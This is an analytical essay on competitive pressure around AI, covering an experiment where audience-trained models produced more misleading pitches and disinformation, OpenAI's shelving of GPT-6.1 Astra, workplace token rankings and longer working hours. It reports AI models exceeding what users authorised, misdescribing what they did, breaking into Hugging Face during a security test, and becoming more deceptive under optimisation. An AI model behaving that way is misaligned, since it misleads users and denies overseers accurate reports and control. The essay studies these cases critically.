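El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but nobody bought anything in the experiment. The 6.3% figure means that the trained Llama won 56.3% of its matchups against its untrained version, 6.3 percentage points more than half. The two figures also come from different training runs. After training with the simpler method, which produced the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.41%, a 5.7% increase. After training with text feedback, which produced a 5.9-point gain, it rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, the 14.0% increase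 in the summary. In 1,024 pitches, that is a rise from about 23 misleading ones to about 27.

Even those four extra pitches are uncertain. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. The two models' rates differed in only one round. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more certain, because disinformation nearly tripled and each model's rate barely changed between rounds.

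The election figures in the summary come from different models. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama. The 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populist language came from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points in that run. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model and method.

#### Whether dishonesty won the customers

Most of Llama's gain in sales must have come from something other than the extra misrepresentation, perhaps livelier writing. Text feedback made another 0.32% of its pitches misleading. Even if each of those pitches had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the gain would have been only 0.16 points, and the actual gain was 5.9. With the simpler method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although the model won almost no more contests than before.

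A seller could therefore discard the pitches that GPT-4o flags and keep nearly all of the advantage. This makes the "bargain" look more like a side effect that a firm could easily avoid by checking than a trade. But GPT-4o may miss milder exaggeration. One trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials" when the untrained model had made no claim about them, and language like this could account for more of the gain.

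El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of Llama's pitches to real people. The 38 people who passed the attention checks preferred the version trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%. If people had no preference, a result this uneven would occur by chance about once in 6,400 tries. That calculation treats the answers as independent, but the same people judged many pairs and each pair had 19 judges, so the true odds of a chance result are higher. The result supports the claim that the training made pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. It can't show that people fell for dishonest pitches, because at a rate of 2.6% only about one of the 49 would have been misleading.

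El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but the flagged share rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. On average, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The effects on sales pitches and populism therefore seem to depend less on the choice of audience than the others, though the same researchers ran this repeat with the same two models.

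The experiment also has no rival firm that responds to the trained model. It tests what can happen when a firm trains a model to win over an audience, which competition gives firms a reason to do. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. El and Zou tried to train a model on election material and OpenAI's training service blocked it, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material.

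### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI stopped the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it reached users. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing.

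OpenAI dropped the release of a new model over safety concerns, which Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls rare for a major developer. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, and it didn't always describe truthfully what it had done. But it was also better at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff, so OpenAI gave up a product that it had good commercial reasons to launch.

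Competition had not eased. On 3 September OpenAI had begun releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). Both companies were preparing to go public. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue.

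Unlike with the GPT-4o update, this time OpenAI had a test for the problem. In the insurer's example, a 10% chance of a fault gave the insurer an expected loss of its own of 100,000. If a test finds the fault, the insurer's loss from launching becomes a near-certain 1 million, which is more than the 300,000 that a delay costs. It would then wait even if it cared nothing for policyholders. A company that knows enough about what would go wrong can stop a launch without becoming more generous.

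OpenAI had also changed how it used such tests. In 2025 it used its deception evaluations mostly to track overall progress, and they didn't directly block a launch. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials went well. The shelving is consistent with OpenAI keeping that promise, although other events probably contributed.

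In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. After that, another model that exceeded its instructions would have been especially damaging to the company. Its business customers would also quickly notice if an agent deleted the wrong files and lied about it, whereas users may never complain about a model that flatters them.

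Waiting may also have hurt OpenAI less than it usually would. The company had just released GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new product to sell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both joined calls that month for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Their support may have made a delay easier to defend.

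OpenAI kept competing after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it anyway with added controls, at first only to businesses. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) found no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI resisted the pressure to launch one model, which probably delayed its next release by only a few weeks.

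### What it means that nobody intended the harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates accidents that happen despite good intentions from corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks for profit. People often say that a company acted "without malicious intent", but that phrase covers both cases, and most people would judge them very differently.

A person acts with malice if they want to cause harm. They show knowing disregard, which lawyers often call recklessness, if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway for some reason other than wanting the harm. They are negligent if they don't realise how serious the risk is but would have with reasonable care. An error is blameless if a careful person with the same information and time would have made it too.

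None of the launches described here shows any sign of malice. The GPT-4o update seems closer to negligence than to blameless error. In OpenAI's favour, the testers' worries were vague, each change to the training had looked good, and the company started to correct the model within three days. But OpenAI already knew that models could be sycophantic, discouraged sycophancy in its guidelines and had researchers studying users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT. With hundreds of millions of people using the product, it should have tested for sycophancy.

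A company can be negligent even if it is hard to say which employee was. At OpenAI, some people had noticed that the model felt wrong, some were studying emotional reliance, and some could see that users liked the update. Perhaps nobody considered all of this together. The people who design the review process are responsible for making sure that happens before a launch.

Bard's release comes closer to knowing disregard, if Bloomberg's account is accurate, because reviewers had told the company that the product wasn't ready. Google's leaders could answer that they judged the remaining risk small for an experimental chatbot that carried warnings. Their defence depends on whether they weighed the reviewers' concerns, which outsiders can't tell. The mistake in Bard's promotional example was ordinary negligence, since anyone could have checked a published fact about a telescope.

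If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it couldn't have explained the kind of harm its tests had revealed as negligence or honest error. The same would be true of another release like GPT-4o. After May 2025, the company knew that users' approval could hide sycophancy, so repeating the decision on the same evidence would have been much harder to excuse.

A seller who trains a model on customers' choices could fall into any of the four categories. One seller might want the model to lie. Another might see misrepresentation increase and keep the model because it sells well. A third might never check, and a fourth might check carefully with a tool that misses the problem. If they all used the same training data and method, their customers would read the same pitches and suffer the same harm, even though some sellers would deserve more blame than others for what they knew or intended.

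If a company had to pay only for risks it knew about, it could reduce its liability by not testing. A negligence standard removes that advantage by also making the company liable for risks that a reasonably careful company would have found.

### Whether it matters who is in charge

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that looking for someone to blame can distract from the real cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), he describes processes that tend to produce the same result whoever fills the roles in them, because if one person refuses to play their part, somebody else takes over.

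Critch illustrates this with a story he calls the Production Web, which Grey and Segerie include among their scenarios. Companies hand over more and more of their management to AI, because companies that do so outcompete the rest. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another, and people can no longer follow or stop what they do. The companies end up consuming resources that humans need to survive, though nobody chose that outcome.

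In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, too, replacing one profit-maximizing manager with another changes nothing, because rushing is the dominant strategy for both. A manager who also cared about losses to the rival or to customers might hold back, but investors could then replace that manager, or the firm could lose its customers to the rival that rushed.

How much one person's refusal matters depends on how the company makes decisions. Suppose an executive wants to launch a product and needs one manager to lead the work. She can ask three managers, each of whom has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one agrees is 99.2%. If the managers become much more scrupulous and each has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is still 87.5%. But if all three must approve the launch, the same change cuts the chance of a launch from 51.2% to 12.5%. A company that wants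 its employees' judgement to count should therefore give some of them the power to stop a launch, and protect them when they use it.

One objection to Critch's argument is that it excuses people who had a choice. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor defence for an executive, and it is often untrue. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company considered withholding the model but chose to release it, and no rival could have released that update in its place.

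The reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't refute Critch's claim about what usually happens. An insurer can predict roughly how many of its drivers will crash next year without excusing any of them. Similarly, we may be able to predict that some firm in a crowded market will cut its testing, even though each firm that does so could have decided otherwise.

GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both sides. It shows that a company under heavy pressure can say no. But OpenAI chose better in 2026 than in 2025 partly because its process had changed. It now had tests that could reveal the problem and a commitment to act on them. People had to choose to make that change, and executives had far more power to do so than the engineers who worked to their deadlines. Executives therefore deserve a correspondingly larger share of the blame when a rushed product causes harm.

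## Usage targets and rankings among employees

A usage target puts pressure on each employee separately, unlike a deadline, which a whole team shares. In 2025 and 2026, several large technology companies began counting how much AI each employee used, and some let staff see how they ranked.

Executives who fear falling behind their rivals want staff to work faster with AI. It can take months to see whether an engineer has become more productive, and even then productivity is hard to measure. Tokens are much easier to count, because AI developers bill large customers for them. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an article for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) reports that some technology leaders defend usage rankings as a way to make programmers change their habits so that the company survives in a fiercely competitive market.

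Meta began with general demands that employees use AI. 404 Media's *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’* describes an executive's message telling programmers to aim for five times their current speed. In 2025, Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, announced that the company would expect "AI-driven impact" from staff the following year. By then, employees' use of AI influenced promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*.

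"Impact" refers to results, but Meta also counted the tokens employees used. 龙玥 writes in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, citing the technology news site The Information, that token use became one of hundreds of measures in Meta's performance system.

### The ranking at Meta

A Meta employee built a ranking of colleagues by the number of tokens they used, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) says The Information revealed the ranking on 6 April 2026. People in Silicon Valley called this kind of competition "tokenmaxxing", which means using as many tokens as possible to look productive.

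Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, that person's tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

At the same price, Meta's total bill would be about $300 million. But Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices and thinks Meta may have paid over $100 million after discounts. Because the estimates vary so much with the assumed price, the token count alone is a poor guide even to what the tokens cost.

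The ranking disappeared two days after the news broke. Gergely reports that Meta abolished it, but Meta told Munis that the employee took it down without being asked. Meta kept a separate official dashboard of software engineers' token use, so engineers still had a reason to monitor their usage.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also sent conflicting messages about token use. He said publicly that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it", he said. "No limit." In an internal memo that April, according to 龙玥, Bosworth warned that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use did not measure impact.

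### How employees raised their figures

Most of the detail about inflated figures comes from engineers who spoke to journalists anonymously. Some described their own behaviour, which makes their accounts more credible. But only a few engineers spoke, and people who dislike a policy are probably more willing to talk about it.

Microsoft had an internal token dashboard from January 2026. An engineer there told Gergely about three ways to raise the count:

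- Ask the AI a question that the documentation already answers, and wait ten times longer for the answer.
- Have it build a prototype of a feature that nobody plans to release, then throw the prototype away.
- Give it a task that would be much faster to do by hand, and watch it fail.

This engineer was fairly new to the company and worried about job security. They wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to reach the top of the ranking.

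Salesforce set a minimum amount that it expected employees to spend on AI coding tools. An engineer there described a desktop display that showed employees their own spending and the minimum, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. The company also set upper limits, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button. Some developers asked the tools to build products unrelated to their jobs.

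Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues ran AI agents that consumed huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. One also linked some service failures to careless AI-written code. This was one engineer's impression, but if it is correct, tokenmaxxing affected Meta's users as well as the company.

Amazon tried to keep its ranking from affecting pay and promotion by telling staff that token use would not count in performance reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers watched the figures anyway, and that some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Their doubts are understandable, because a manager who has seen the ranking can't easily forget it when writing a review. Since an employee can start a pointless task in a minute at the company's expense, even a slight suspicion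 that the figures matter is enough to make it seem worthwhile.

### Why the average keeps rising

Many Salesforce developers looked up what their colleagues spent on AI and aimed slightly above the average, but not everyone can be above average. If every employee spends 10% more each month than the previous month's average, the average rises by 10% a month and after a year is about 3.1 times its original level (1.1 to the power 12). An engineer who started at $170 a month would then spend about $530 and have the same rank.

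Ranking employees by token use creates positional competition, in which one person's rise is another's fall. It is also an arms race if the extra tokens produce nothing useful. Each employee does a little more to keep the same rank, like the firms in the model of automation with the Red Queen effect.

The increase depends heavily on how many people take part. The table shows the average after twelve months as a multiple of its starting value.

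| Who aims 10% above last month's average | What the others do | Average after a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | – | 3.1 |
| **Nine in ten** | Keep to their original level | 2.0 |
| **Half** | Keep to their original level | 1.1 |
| **Half** | Match last month's average | 1.8 |

If half the staff ignore the contest, they hold down average usage, which soon stops rising. But if the company requires them to keep up with the average, usage continues to rise by 5% a month. A minimum tied to the average can therefore do more to sustain the contest than a prize for the winner, because it also applies to people who don't want to compete.

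### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is useful because it tends to rise and fall with something people care about. When people are rewarded for the measure itself, they find ways to raise it without improving what it stood for.

Suppose Ana uses 30 million tokens a month on useful work and Ben uses 10 million. A manager who wants to know which of them has found good uses for AI can compare their token counts and correctly pick Ana. Then the company starts ranking employees by token use, and Ben leaves an agent running overnight on a pointless project, which adds 40 million tokens. His count is now 50 million, so the manager asks him to train the team. The company has paid for the wasted tokens and can no longer rely on token counts to identify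 employees like Ana.

Gergely compares token counts to lines of code, an older measure of programmers' productivity. Programmers could pad their code to raise the count, and the best ones often solved a problem with less code. Token counts are even easier to inflate, since an agent can use tokens while the programmer sleeps.

A strange ranking can have causes other than cheating. On Microsoft's dashboard, some of the heaviest users were very senior engineers who had previously written little code, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings. They may have been showing off, or agents may have let them build things again for the first time in years, and the token count would be the same either way.

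### Why employers wanted a target

Employers had a reasonable case for pushing people to try the tools. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that "humans are rigid in how they do things" and that most won't try something new without an incentive. DORA found that about 30% of developers trusted AI's output only a little or not at all. Some may have had good reasons, but someone who tried a weak model in 2024 and never went back wouldn't know how much the tools had improved.

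Colleagues also learn from early users. An employee who spends a week finding out that an agent can update old test code may save every colleague that week, but won't get all the credit. Employees may therefore experiment too little on their own, just as firms may wait for one another to find out whether a tool works. Conaway adds that a company can use token counts to find its heaviest users and ask them to teach others.

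But a ranking also gives those users a reason to keep what they know to themselves. Conaway mentions reports of developers hiding their best prompts from colleagues to outcompete them. The reports are second-hand, but the incentive is clear, because someone competing for rank loses by helping a rival, even when the company gains.

The engineer Bosworth singled out as his best is an example of the gain employers hoped for. If tokens double the cost of an engineer who then does five times as much work, each unit of work costs 60% less. But one top engineer is weak evidence about everyone else. If the same extra spending makes an engineer only 50% more productive, each unit of work costs a third more.

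Shopify, the e-commerce company, kept encouraging employees to use AI but reduced the competition among them. In 2025 it built what may have been the first token leaderboard, and it celebrated the people at the top. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people competing for first place. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access immediately, and the employee can restore it if the increase was deliberate. Thawar said the cut-offs had helped Shopify catch runaway agents and find faults in its own systems.

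Thawar also talks to the heaviest spenders about what they are building, and this may matter more than the new name. An employee who expects to explain a $1,000 bill to the head of engineering has little to gain from inflating it. Thawar has found it more useful to look for people whose individual tokens are expensive, since they are often doing interesting, difficult work. This is the company's own account of its success, and we can't tell from it how much the dashboard contributed.

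Conaway suggests measuring token use by team, application or purpose, because individual scores do harm and company-wide totals mean little. Teams could still inflate their totals, but teammates would at least have a reason to share what works.

### When the bills arrived

Companies retreated from tokenmaxxing within months, mainly because of cost. Users with a personal subscription have to stop when they reach their limit, but large companies also pay for the tokens their staff use, so every wasted task adds to the bill (The Star, *Tech workers maxed out their AI use*, 2026). Summarising a meeting may take a few hundred tokens, while writing code for a new feature can take tens of thousands.

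Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' use, Fortune (2026) reports. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-June, AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also setting limits and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

Microsoft followed in August, when Jay Parikh, who runs its CoreAI division, told employees that tokenmaxxing was "not what we are optimizing for". *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company made a model that uses fewer tokens the default for internal use. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that it also introduced budget limits but still wanted to be an "AI-first" company.

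Competition between employees explains only part of these bills. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) that token costs at many of the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling "almost every other month". At that pace, costs would grow 64-fold in a year, whereas they would only triple if everyone aimed 10% above the average. Much of the rest probably comes from agents that call a model repeatedly and staff who use the most expensive model to write an email. Meta may also have had less choice than the others, since Google was restricting the tokens it supplied to Meta, according to a June Financial Times report cited by Gizmodo.

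The speed of the retreat makes sense because employers paid most of the cost of tokenmaxxing themselves and saw it on their bills every month. When insurers skip testing, by contrast, policyholders bear most of the harm, so the insurers can ignore it for years. Each employer also had authority over everyone in its contest and could change the rules for all of them at once, which no company can do to its rivals.

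A spending cap controls the AI bill but doesn't make usage a better measure of employees' work. If everyone can spend $300 a month, Ben can still waste all of his while Ana runs out halfway through a useful project. The cap mainly limits how far they can push each other to use more.

### How many workers were affected

The famous cases of usage targets and rankings came from unusual companies. The typical firm spends so little on AI that there is hardly any usage to rank. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that the top 1% of firms spent $7,500 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $11.38, according to Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*.

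AI use varied widely even within Microsoft. In a leaked spreadsheet, about 350 employees reported their AI spending over 28 days. The median was about $300, but a few people spent more than $10,000, and one spent $28,000. Employees filled in the sheet voluntarily, and heavy users may have been more willing to report their figures than people who spent almost nothing.

Some companies outside this group also reconsidered. Duolingo, the language-learning company, decided in 2025 to make AI use a separate performance measure, but dropped the decision after employees complained that it encouraged using AI for its own sake. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that if AI can't help someone do a job well, "we're not going to force you". According to SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, the consulting firm Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because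 of the cost.

In SHRM's early 2026 survey of workers around the world, one in three were at least moderately concerned that they might lose their job within a year because of their organisation's introduction of AI. That fear could lead people to make a show of using AI, as it did for the new engineer at Microsoft, but it could equally lead them to avoid a tool they think will replace them. The survey didn't cover pressure to be seen using AI, so it can't show how many people inflated their usage figures.

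### The lawsuit by Meta employees

Usage counts can also harm employees who aren't competing to raise them. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of them sued, claiming that Meta chose whom to dismiss using token dashboards, keystroke records and algorithmically assisted performance rankings, among other methods. According to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), all 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they say the process counted their absence against them.

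The employees allege that Meta did not adjust their scores for leave. An engineer who uses 100 million tokens a month and takes four months of parental leave in a six-month review period would total 200 million, compared with 600 million for a colleague who uses tokens at the same rate and takes no leave. Dividing each total by the months worked would give both of them 100 million a month.

Meta says that people, not AI, made all the decisions, and denies that employees' use of AI was a basis for choosing whom to lay off or for performance reviews, according to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. In July, Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order to stop the layoffs. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found the employees had raised "serious questions" about whether Meta broke the law, but that later payments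 could compensate them for most of the harm. He also noted that they "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to rebut Meta's account.

On 24 August, Judge Orrick said that the Meta workers were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order either, and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration, a private process that their contracts require (Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). His comments do not settle whether Meta used token counts to choose whom to lay off. If the claims go to arbitration, other employees may never find out, because the process is confidential.

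### Meta's new review guidance

A week after that hearing, Meta removed "usage of AI" from the criteria it tells managers to assess and noted in its new guidance that good results "can be supported by AI or other means", WIRED reports. Two executives told engineers that Meta would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. They added that adoption was not a goal in itself and that AI agents already assisted with 93% of the company's code changes, according to 龙玥. With use that widespread, a target would have led few more employees to adopt AI.

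A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. This is hard to reconcile with the old guidance, which evidently mentioned both AI use and that label. But the guidance doesn't prove that token counts decided anyone's rating, and it is even weaker evidence about the layoffs.

Some employees welcomed the change because they no longer felt they had to use AI where it made no sense. But their token use kept rising, partly because they were testing Hatch, a new Meta agent that uses more tokens than earlier tools. They also believed that managers still wanted proof that they could use AI well. Some feared that Meta would cut more jobs if Hatch made them more productive.

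## Longer hours and rising standards among workers

An accountant who uses AI to finish a five-hour job in three could spend the other two hours at home, but she may well spend them on more work, even if nobody ranks her by the tokens she uses. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that companies tend to keep the time new technology saves, and that the personal computer extended the working day into evenings and weekends. In its author's 2018 survey, 34% of workers said they would choose a four-day week if their pay stayed the same, and 28% chose five days. Since they didn't have to give up any income for a shorter week, their answers don't show how much they wanted one.

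Extra work isn't always a sign of pressure. If AI lets a freelance accountant earn more per hour, she may choose longer hours and be better off, and she would keep working them even if everybody else went home at five. An employee, however, may stay late only because her colleagues do, and would leave at five if they did.

### Akerlof's rat race

Employees who want the same promotion are in positional competition, as are employees whose company ranks them by token use. If ten analysts each work an extra hour a day to win the promotion, they all get more tired without improving their chances.

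In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (1976), the economist George Akerlof explained why able people in particular may overwork. In his model, an employer can't tell how able each worker is but can see the speed of the assembly line each is willing to join. Faster lines attract abler workers and pay more. To avoid being paid as if they were less able, able workers join a faster line than they would like.

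The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose half of a firm's staff are able, and the firm pays a bonus to those it believes are able. Every worker would give up at most nine hours of free time a week for the bonus. An extra task takes an able worker one hour and the others 1.5 hours. The others would do up to six extra tasks for the bonus, so an able worker has to do slightly more than six to be told apart from them. This takes about six hours, so the able worker's net gain from the bonus is worth only about three hours of free time.

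Now suppose the firm bans the extra tasks and gives every worker half of the bonus, which costs it the same. Able workers then gain 4.5 hours instead of three, and the others gain 4.5 hours instead of nothing. Nobody loses if the extra tasks were worth nothing to the firm. But an able worker can't get this result by giving up the extra tasks on their own, because the firm would mistake them for a less able worker.

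AI changes how many extra tasks it takes to stand out. The table shows four cases.

| | Time per extra task (able worker) | Time per extra task (others) | Extra tasks needed | Able worker's extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 6 | 6 |
| **AI halves both times** | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours | 12 | 6 |
| **AI helps the others more** | 0.5 hours | 0.6 hours | 15 | 7.5 |
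| **AI makes everyone equally fast** | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | No number works | 0 |

If AI halves the time everyone needs for a task, the standard doubles and able workers still give up six hours. If AI helps less able workers more, able workers have to give up more time to stay ahead. Once everyone is equally fast, the firm can't judge ability from extra tasks, so it has no reason to reward them.

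### Longer days in American time diaries

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for longer hours in the American Time Use Survey, in which each person describes one day in 15-minute steps. They used 124,385 diaries from 2004 to 2023 and left out the technology sector.

Because the diaries don't record who used AI, Jiang and colleagues had a GPT model compare the tasks of about 950 occupations with some 9,000 heavily cited AI patents and score each match from 1 to 10. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its scores for patents from the past five years. Management analysts were among the most exposed, and barbers and dancers among the least.

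Jiang and colleagues then compared occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI exposure. People in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours a week longer, after adjusting for age, education, industry and other characteristics. Some occupations have always had long hours, whatever their exposure to AI. When the researchers removed these lasting differences, the gap shrank to 1.15 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2 hours.

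Most of the technology behind this result is older than generative AI. The influential AI patents that Jiang and colleagues list include Apple's touch gestures and a doorbell communication system. Their long comparison may therefore reflect digital technology in general more than chatbots.

A separate test compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, using a measure of exposure to generative AI specifically. Weekly working time rose 3.75 hours more in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one, and leisure fell 3.85 hours more. The test used only about 8,100 diaries, so the confidence interval for the working time estimate is wide, from 0.9 to 6.6 hours.

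ChatGPT is unlikely to explain a change this large by itself, because few American businesses reported using AI in 2023. Suppose a third of the people in the more exposed occupation used ChatGPT and nobody in the other one did. If only the users worked longer, each would have had to add more than 11 hours a week to account for the change. Some people may have worked longer to keep up with colleagues who used ChatGPT, but chance and other changes after the pandemic probably account for part of the rise.

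#### Three reasons for longer hours

Jiang and colleagues find support for three explanations, one of which is productivity. Hours rose most in occupations where AI was rated by the GPT model as mainly helping workers instead of replacing them, and hourly pay rose there too. Within an occupation, the same step up the ranking was associated with 1.3 more hours a week and about 2.3% more pay per hour. Some of these people may have worked longer because the work paid better.

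Another explanation for the longer hours is that employers monitor workers more closely. Many people began working from home in 2020, and employers bought software to watch them. Among jobs that people can do from home, the workweek grew by 2.2 hours more in occupations with high exposure to AI surveillance than in those with low exposure. Self-employed people, who have no employer watching them, showed no such rise.

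The last is that workers received too little of the gain to want more time off. People usually take more leisure as they become better off. But on Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, satisfaction was slightly lower in the more exposed occupations, by 0.026 on a five-point scale. The difference is tiny, but satisfaction should have been higher if AI had given workers both better pay and an easier life.

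Fear of dismissal seems to have mattered less. In Glassdoor reviews, greater exposure to AI was associated with more complaints about surveillance but not about job security. But the reviews end in June 2023, long before the cuts at Block and Meta. Workers can also compete for bonuses and promotions when their jobs are safe.

### How rivalry between firms can lengthen the day

Jiang and colleagues report that hours rose most in "competitive labor and product markets". They call a labour market competitive when workers have little bargaining power, for example because a few employers do most of the hiring. Hours rose less where employers competed harder for workers.

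The table shows how much weekly hours rose with the same step up the ranking, but here occupations are ranked by how much AI helps their workers. Each row compares the quarter of the sample it describes with everyone else.

| Quarter of the sample | Rise in hours there | Rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Most vacancies per worker** | −0.85 | 2.05 |
| **Hiring spread over the most employers** | 0.8 | 1.55 |
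| **Industry sales concentrated in the fewest firms** | −0.15 | 1.4 |
| **Firms' products least like their rivals'** | 0.65 | 1.25 |

The differences for vacancies and concentrated sales are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for the number of employers is borderline, and the difference for similar products could easily be due to chance.

Competition in product markets can lengthen the working day. As in the two-firm output example, competing firms pass much of the saving from AI on to customers and have little left to share with their staff, who then have less reason to take time off. Customers may also come to expect the speed of the fastest firm, so its rivals ask more of their workers. A firm with few competitors can keep more of the saving and has less need to hurry. Workers with plenty of other job offers can also insist on reasonable hours.

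This explanation is plausible, but observational data can't establish it. Industries with few firms differ from crowded ones in other ways, such as regulation and union strength, that could also limit hours. Jiang and colleagues also measured competition only among listed companies. A stronger test would be to give AI tools to randomly chosen firms in both kinds of industry and record how long their staff worked.

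### A company where nobody had to use AI

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw work expand at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Their study ran from April to December 2025, according to heise online's *Study*, and they published early results in February 2026. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, ITPro reports. Ye regularly observed people at work and attended meetings on site, and conducted more than 40 interviews.

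Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. In an interview with Counts for the university, Ye described people who took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Some ran several AI agents at once while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

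Much of this began as enthusiasm. People spoke of momentum while they were using the tools, and some described feeling stretched or unable to switch off only when they looked back. Ye thinks that expectations then gradually rise, so that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees also felt an unspoken pressure when they saw how much more their colleagues were doing. One employee said of AI, "You just work the same amount or even more."

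Enthusiasm can thus lead workers to compete without meaning to. Suppose one engineer spends her evenings building a tool because she enjoys it. Her manager now sees how much one person can do in a week. A colleague who spends his evenings with his children looks slow by comparison, so he may start working evenings too.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused. The company might have become busier in 2025 anyway, because of a new product or a large customer. Technology workers may also be unusually keen to experiment. The diary study can't serve as the comparison, because it excluded the technology sector and ended two years earlier.

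Ye suggests that teams protect time for uninterrupted work and deal with non-urgent AI output in batches. This is easier when the whole team does it, because someone who does it alone may seem less committed for answering last.

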